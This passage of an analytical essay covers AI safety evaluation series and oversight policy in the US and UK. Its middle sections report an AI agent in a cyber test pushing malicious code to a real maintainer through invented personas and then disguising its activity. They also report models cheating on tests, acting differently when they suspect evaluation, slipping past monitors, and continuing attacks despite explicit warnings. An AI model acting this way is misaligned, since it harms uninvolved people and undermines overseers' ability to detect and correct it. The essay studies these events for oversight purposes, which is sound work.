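Even that comparison is imperfect. In the first round, models often refused to help with safety research, but in the second, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 hardly ever did. A model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it, so the two zeros are not quite equivalent, because the newer models had more chances to sabotage the research and did not.

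### American comparisons and joint tests

In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, while the American reference models complied with 8 per cent.

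A comparison of this kind shows how models differ at one moment, not how they change. It can also lead testers to adopt a relative standard. If CAISI always measured Chinese models against the best American models of the day, the gap could close because American safeguards had got worse. The raw percentages are therefore more useful for detecting drift than the gap between them. Because anyone can download DeepSeek's models, no company can withdraw access to the old versions, and CAISI's testers can run a new test on all of them years later.

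In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and compared each with earlier models.

Joint tests by the wider international network of government institutes have served a different purpose. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, the participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents properly, and treated the scores as secondary. Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages, and Britain's led the work on cybersecurity. The participants also examined how well AI models judge other models' behaviour, which matters because no institute has enough staff to read every transcript.

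Such exercises could make a baseline possible, though they do not yet provide one. Two institutes that run the same test in the same way can check each other's results, and either could continue the series if the other stopped. In 2026 the British institute also agreed to share research findings with its Australian counterpart and to work with the German government (UK AISI).

### The July 2026 incident

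The most alarming result so far came from a test that went wrong. In late July 2026 the institute was comparing an existing cyber range (a simulated network for hacking exercises) with a new one. It ran seven models a total of 122 times across the two ranges and asked them to find a protected piece of data. It deliberately gave them internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters, as it normally did.

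On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that Claude Mythos 5 had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source software project. The model had invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the model in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

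The institute stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs:

- Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs.
- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.
- The remaining five models took none in 44 runs.

One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

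UK AISI had itself given the models internet access, so they had not escaped from anything. It said it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations, and admitted that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It also had not told the models to stay off the internet or leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that well-trained models needed to be told.

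The institute's rule on internet access stayed the same while the models became much more capable, so the same permission carried more risk every year. This is a form of drift inside the body that is supposed to detect it. The institute measured the models' growing ability in its own cyber series and used the results to inform governments and developers, but apparently not to set a threshold at which its own precautions had to change.

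Outside experts disagreed about how much to blame it. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, faulted the lack of monitoring, while Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, called the set-up reasonable practice. Vaughan's account of the shuttle suggests that both can be right.

### The replays

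On 23 October the institute and Anthropic each published an investigation of the model's behaviour. A few researchers from each had read the full transcripts and discussed their findings, but the two organisations reached their conclusions separately. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The main question was whether Mythos 5 had simply made a mistake. During the test it had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. To find out whether it really lacked the information to know better, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident without any connection to the internet:

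1. They stopped the original record just before the model submitted the malicious change.
2. They took the summary of its earlier work that a model relies on during long tasks, and added facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.
3. They let the model carry on with the task, while a simulator produced realistic responses to its actions.
4. Separately, they asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person and fall outside the exercise.

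With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered the question correctly. But even with 16 facts, it attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it noticed that the project contained a file for an AI coding tool and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI, though many human programmers use such tools. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers identified supported the conclusion that let the model continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to complete the task. They acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is indirect, because they do not know how Anthropic trained the model.

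Anthropic had already concluded from a similar incident of its own that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's reasoning made the attack look legitimate.

### Eight models in the same scenarios

The institute then checked whether other models had the same problem. It built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a clear target, ran eight models through them, and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

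| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

These results are easier to compare across models than those from the cyber tasks or the sabotage tests, because the institute ran old and new models through the same scenarios under the same conditions, rather than comparing a new score with one from a different test two years earlier. The figure for Opus 4.8 is still doubtful, since the model often ran out of room for text before it finished and might otherwise have attacked more.

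Anthropic's models got much worse and then much better, while OpenAI's got worse with each generation. Greater ability may partly explain why models got worse. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, their main stated reason was that the attack looked impractical, not that it would be wrong, so a more capable model that reasoned the same way would attack more often. But ability cannot be the whole explanation. In a separate analysis of cheating in cyber tests, UK AISI found that every model tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear trend as models became more capable. It concluded that how a company trains a model matters a great deal.

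Some of these models behaved very differently in the replays. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery in the 100 scenarios, and Opus 5 hardly ever did, but both frequently attacked in the replays, even in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The scenarios began after failed attempts to solve the challenge, whereas the replays began just before an attack that another model had already prepared. Continuing a bad plan may be easier for a model than inventing one. An institute could use either test to compare successive models, but if it switched tests between generations, it would learn almost nothing about whether models had improved.

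According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the newer Claude models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. The institute says it cannot confidently credit better training, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect a test.

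### What breaks a series

Once models reach the maximum score on a test, an institute needs harder tasks, and the new scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones. The best remedy is to give the same models both the old test and the new one. The institute did something close to this in July, when it ran seven models on an old and a new cyber range. OpenAI did the same on a small scale when it published Astra's results on two biology tests it was about to retire.

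Testers usually give a model software that lets it run programs, search for information or plan its work. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* says such tools remain a key factor in what AI can do. Suppose an old model solved 30 per cent of a set of tasks with the tools of its time, and a new model solves 50 per cent with better tools. If the old model solves 42 per cent with those better tools, only 8 of the 20 points come from the new model.

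An institute that wants to know how dangerous AI has become should use the best tools available for each test, because attackers will, but to learn what changed in the model, it should hold the tools constant. It can answer both questions only if it can still run the old model, and developers often retire models after a year or two.

**Changed access.** The July incident has probably broken the continuity of the institute's cyber test results. The institute used to give models open internet access routinely in these tests, but now requires someone to justify it. It is also adding monitoring that can block a model's actions during a test. These changes were necessary, but they mean that a model might score lower in 2027 than its predecessor did in early 2026 because it could no longer download a useful program. The institute could rerun a few older models under the new rules to avoid mistaking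 a lower score for greater safety.

A misconfigured test can do similar damage. In some of the July runs, faulty instructions led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the intended task. The institute thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, so a series of misbehaviour tests also has to keep the difficulty steady.

The most serious problem is that models can recognise tests, which can make a dangerous model look safe. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test (a test of its conduct rather than its skill) in only 2 per cent of runs. Later Anthropic models did so far more often. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 per cent of cases.

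A hypothetical model attacks in 30 per cent of cases when it does not suspect a test and never attacks when it does. If it suspects a test in 2 per cent of tests, testers will measure an attack rate of 29.4 per cent. If its successor has the same tendencies but suspects a test in 96 per cent of tests, they will measure 1.2 per cent. The series would show a large improvement, even though the two models would behave identically when they did not suspect a test.

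The real effect of evaluation awareness is unknown, because a model that mentions the possibility of a test does not necessarily believe in it or act on it. Anthropic uses a stricter measure, based on signs inside the model that awareness of a test shaped a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) reports that the company found such awareness in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the series for this effect.

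Suspicion that a test is not real can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The results were in fact fabricated, and GPT-6 Astra might have attacked more freely because it thought nobody could be hurt. OpenAI's rising figures may therefore overstate the danger, while Anthropic's falling figures may understate it.

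Järviniemi and colleagues sensibly suggest that in such cases testers should treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model believed its surroundings were simulated. Mythos 5 also said its targets were simulated, but they were real people. The rule matters for drift because without it a company could explain away every bad result on the grounds that the model had seen through the test. Testers should not treat good behaviour as important evidence if the model suspected a test, since the suspicion gave it a reason to behave well.

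More realistic tests would help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that the models in the first round of sabotage tests could not reliably distinguish the test from real deployment data. But those models are several generations old, and newer ones may be able to recognize the same test.

In May 2026 the institute published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a forecast of how AI systems might become harder to audit and monitor, based partly on 25 expert interviews. The institute then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties were weakening by December, some faster than the institute had anticipated. Because the forecast was already public, the institute could not quietly lower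 its expectations to match what it found.

### Has any result forced a response?

No result in any of these series is publicly known to have triggered a binding response, such as a compulsory pause, a required safeguard or a withdrawn model. The British institute cannot order one, and the government says the trends report is not intended to make policy recommendations.

The results do have informal effects. Developers have fixed weaknesses that the institute found. After the July incident, the institute disabled internal access to the most capable models and changed its own rules for testing. Anthropic cited the incident when it raised its misalignment rating in August, but the higher rating triggered no new safeguard. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of that month, promised an in-depth analysis, which the company delivered in October.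 All of these steps were voluntary.

The attack rate in the OpenAI figures rose from 0 to 7 to 32 per cent over three models, which is the kind of pattern a longitudinal baseline exists to reveal. There may be an innocent explanation, given how often Astra thought the results were fake. But OpenAI has no published threshold tied to this test, so it did not have to explain the rise or act on it.

A developer could commit in advance to respond to such a series. For example, it could promise that if its models' attack rate rose more than ten percentage points above the lowest in the series, it would hold back the next release until it had explained the increase and the institute had published a reply. Measuring from the lowest rate would keep a run of small increases from going unnoticed.

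One reason not to tie consequences to these tests is that a developer that expected a bad score to delay a product might give the institute less access, or train its models to do well on the known scenarios. The institute could reduce the risk of such training by keeping some scenarios secret and reusing them in each round, but it can do little to stop developers from limiting access while access remains voluntary.

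## Whether oversight survives a change of government

Ministers and officials chose to set up the British and American institutes that test AI models, and their successors can reverse that decision. Since 2023 the United States has changed president, Britain has changed governing party, and Congress and the White House have tried several times to override state AI laws. Executive orders, agencies and statutes have fared differently under these pressures.

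### Biden's reporting duty

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2, printed in the Federal Register (2023), directed the Commerce Secretary to make developers of the most powerful models report regularly on:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training from attack
- who held each model's weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, including tests on biological weapons, hacking and self-replication.

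The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report it. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days, so officials would have known who could train a covered model before anyone did. These figures applied only until the Commerce Secretary set others.

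No result required a company to stop. The duty gave the government a record of successive models that did not depend on what companies chose to publish.

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 so that presidents could direct industry for national defence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, criticises this use of a Cold War law and points out that the order was also a response to worries about discrimination and lost jobs. The objection is weaker for the reporting duty, which concerned weapons and hacking, than for the order as a whole.

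In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required quarterly reports, but it had not adopted the rule when Biden left office. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump issued an order that revoked many of Biden's, including the one on AI, which had lasted less than fifteen months. To repeal a finished regulation, his officials would normally have had to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that a court could review.

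### A new order in 2026

For more than a year, the new administration showed little interest in a replacement. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) writes that the administration dismissed national security concerns about AI for months and dealt with AI mainly by trying to override state safety laws. He dates the change in attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities.

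Trump postponed a new AI executive order in May and signed it in early June. Much of it concerns cyber defence, such as giving hospitals and banks access to advanced models, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). The rest sets up a classified testing process to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". The National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other agencies (Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026)).

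The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that some of the new order's tasks are similar to those in Biden's order. But oversight under the new order is voluntary, and the order does not require licensing.

The new trigger depends on a model's ability instead of computing power. Unlike Biden's, which was public, it is secret, so nobody outside the government could tell if the NSA raised the passing score as models improved.

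On 29 September Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as the start of an era of "super intelligence". The same day, the White House announced its agreement with leading developers on audits and internal controls. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with companies rather than regulating them.

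Days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By early December the force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*) suggest that the administration's approach already amounts to requiring approval before release.

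After cancelling a duty to report, Trump became more closely involved in releases than the government had been under Biden's order. Executive action can tighten oversight quickly, but Trump or a successor could drop the new arrangements just as fast.

### The American institute

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) shortly after Biden signed his order. Although no act of Congress created the institute, revoking the order did not close it.

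The US AI Safety Institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and attacked the use of national security as a pretext for regulation. He kept voluntary testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. He also told CAISI to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American companies and to assess foreign models. Its comparison of DeepSeek with American models three months later fits that last instruction.

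The institute's agreements with developers survived the change of government. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. In September 2025 both companies described how testers from the institute, now renamed CAISI, had helped them find weaknesses in their systems. By then the order had been revoked, the director had left and the word "safety" had been dropped from the institute's name. Either side could still have ended the working relationship at any time.

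The institute's consortium, a forum of companies, universities and other groups, kept "safety" in its name for longer than the institute did. In May 2026 the government removed the word and directed the consortium towards "innovation and adoption", according to Informed Citizen's *The Drill*. The essay overstates the change by comparing it to bricking up a building's fire exits, since the consortium helped to develop guidance and CAISI did the testing. The essay also described Trump's new order as dead a few weeks before he signed it.

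Vacancies may damage oversight more than new names do. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The news came eleven days before the deadline for the classified testing process, which NIST was helping to design.

A law would not fully protect oversight from a change of government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a proposal for compulsory testing, argues that such a requirement binds only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. A government that disliked the requirement could keep it in law and let CAISI shrink.

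### The British institute

Britain's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office.

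After the name change, the institute kept working on the risk that AI systems might escape human control, though the new name had suggested a retreat from it. It tested whether models would sabotage safety research and forecast how they might become harder to monitor. Other public bodies could cover the topics it dropped.

Its data series on apprentice-level hacking tasks also survived the change of government and the new name. The series starts in early 2024 under the Conservatives and continues into 2025 under Labour. The bigger threats to it have been technical, such as new limits on internet access during tests.

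The US institute ran its joint tests under Biden and its DeepSeek comparison under Trump to answer different questions, so the results don't form a series that a change of government could have broken.

The British institute is part of a government department. Ministers set it up without an act of Parliament, and a future minister could close it the same way. Companies give it access to their models voluntarily, so its record depends on the goodwill of both ministers and companies.

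### Attempts to override state laws

The US Constitution lets Congress pre-empt state laws, or displace them with federal law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

Republican leaders then failed to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill, which Congress passed in December. Pre-emption also divided the parties on children's online safety, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

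On 11 December 2025, Trump tried to bypass Congress with an executive order. It directed the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with those laws.

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. To overturn SB 53, the task force would have to persuade a court that the law was invalid, for example because it unconstitutionally interfered with trade between states. SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks after Trump's order and was still in force in December 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month as the order, but only after legislators agreed to cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million.

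Congress returned to the subject in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have suspended for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). One safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because its pre-emption was so sweeping.

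Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, after seven weeks. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes this unusual speed as welcome. The Act narrowed the draft's pre-emption to three functions. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared House committees, but none had reached the floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The argument for pre-emption is better than its history suggests. Representative Scott Peters, one of the bill's cosponsors, wants uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). A single federal office could also keep a complete record of incidents, which the state laws will split up.

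Whether oversight survives depends mainly on what replaces the state laws. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups urged the Senate not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards, and asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed. The moratorium the Senate rejected had no federal standard behind it, so it would have removed thresholds without replacing them.

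### Three bills in December 2026

By early December three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress or in draft, and none would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues describe the main differences:

- **FRONTIER Act.** Trahan's revised version relies on independent organisations to check developers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who co-led the July version, has not formally joined the new one.
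- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would create a licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model. It also relies on independent organisations to do the checking.
- **SAFE AI Act.** This draft, from two Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet standards set by the government, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities.

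The SAFE AI Act does the most to remove companies' control over thresholds. Representative Sara Jacobs describes it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. Apart from emergency powers to halt a model, the Act would have little effect on the next few generations of models.

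Thresholds under the draft could also still drift after a change of government. It would write the duty into law but leave the standards to the Commerce Department, so a later secretary might be able to weaken them without a new law.

All this depends on a bill passing. Bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump can still veto its bills.

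State law has already shaped the federal proposals. The July text of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defines catastrophic risk with the same casualty and damage figures as SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus on requiring published safety frameworks, even though the federal government had been opposing the states that required them.

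### Do statutes last longer?

| Rule or body | Legal basis | Change it met | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duty | Executive order under the Defense Production Act | New president, January 2025 | Lost, but California and New York use the same 10²⁶ trigger |
| US AI Safety Institute | Decision of the Commerce Department | New president, January 2025 | Kept its voluntary testing under a new name, with a mission tilted towards competition |
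| Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements | New president and the institute's new name | Cooperation continued in 2025 |
| US consortium | Decision of NIST | New federal priorities, May 2026 | Renamed and pointed towards adoption |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Decision of ministers | New governing party, July 2024 | Kept and renamed, without its work on bias |
| SB 53 | State statute | Federal attempts at pre-emption, 2025–2026 | Kept |
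| EU AI Act | EU regulation | Amending law, 2026 | Rules for the most capable models kept, most high-risk rules postponed |

The table fits the common view that statutes last longer than executive action, but the evidence is limited. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, so by early December 2026 the law was slightly younger than Biden's order had been when Trump revoked it. SB 53 has also never faced a hostile state government. Its first change of governor comes in January 2027, when Newsom's final term ends. A new governor could not repeal the law alone but could understaff the office that receives incident reports.

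Legislatures also delay or weaken laws they have already passed. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and postponed it in August 2025, before it had taken effect. New York cut the fines in its RAISE Act before the act applied to anyone. Both cases suggest that a statute is most vulnerable to change between its passage and the date it takes effect, when companies can still lobby against it and nobody yet depends on it. For the SAFE AI Act, that period would last 18 months.

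A statute protects a rule from opponents who do not control the legislature that passed it. Trump could quickly cancel Biden's order, but SB 53 was still in force a year after his order against state AI laws. A statute protects its own text much better than it protects the funding and staff needed to carry it out.

The fate of the institutes depended less on their legal basis. Neither was backed by a statute, yet both kept testing because new governments still wanted to know what the models could do. After Mythos, the Trump administration wanted to know more. Being useful is weak protection, though, because a government that stops worrying about AI will also stop seeing a reason to measure it.

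### The case for letting new governments change the rules

Elections are supposed to change policy. The Republican Party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's executive order, which contained the reporting duty, and Trump then did so openly. Because Biden had imposed the duty without a vote in Congress, he would have little ground to object to Trump removing it the same way.

Early thresholds may also be wrong. Making the threshold of 10²⁶ operations permanent in 2023 would have locked in a guess about which models would be dangerous. New governments have less reason to defend old mistakes, and they can correct a rule by tightening or loosening it, as Trump's own reversal shows.

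Trump's revocation fits the definition of threshold drift in one respect, since he cited no evidence that the risk had fallen, but it was sudden and public. Voters may decide to accept more risk in exchange for faster progress, and no test result can prove them wrong about what they value. Quiet changes, such as letting an office lose its staff or raising a secret passing score, are harder to defend on these grounds because voters get no chance to approve or object.

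The stronger objection to the revocation is that it ended the record-keeping along with the rule. A government that thinks a threshold is too strict can relax it and still keep a way to check that decision. For example, a new administration that wanted to raise the reporting trigger from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations could require reports at both levels for one more year and publish how many models the change would exempt and what the tests on them had found. The next government would then have evidence about the change, whether it wanted to raise or lower the threshold.
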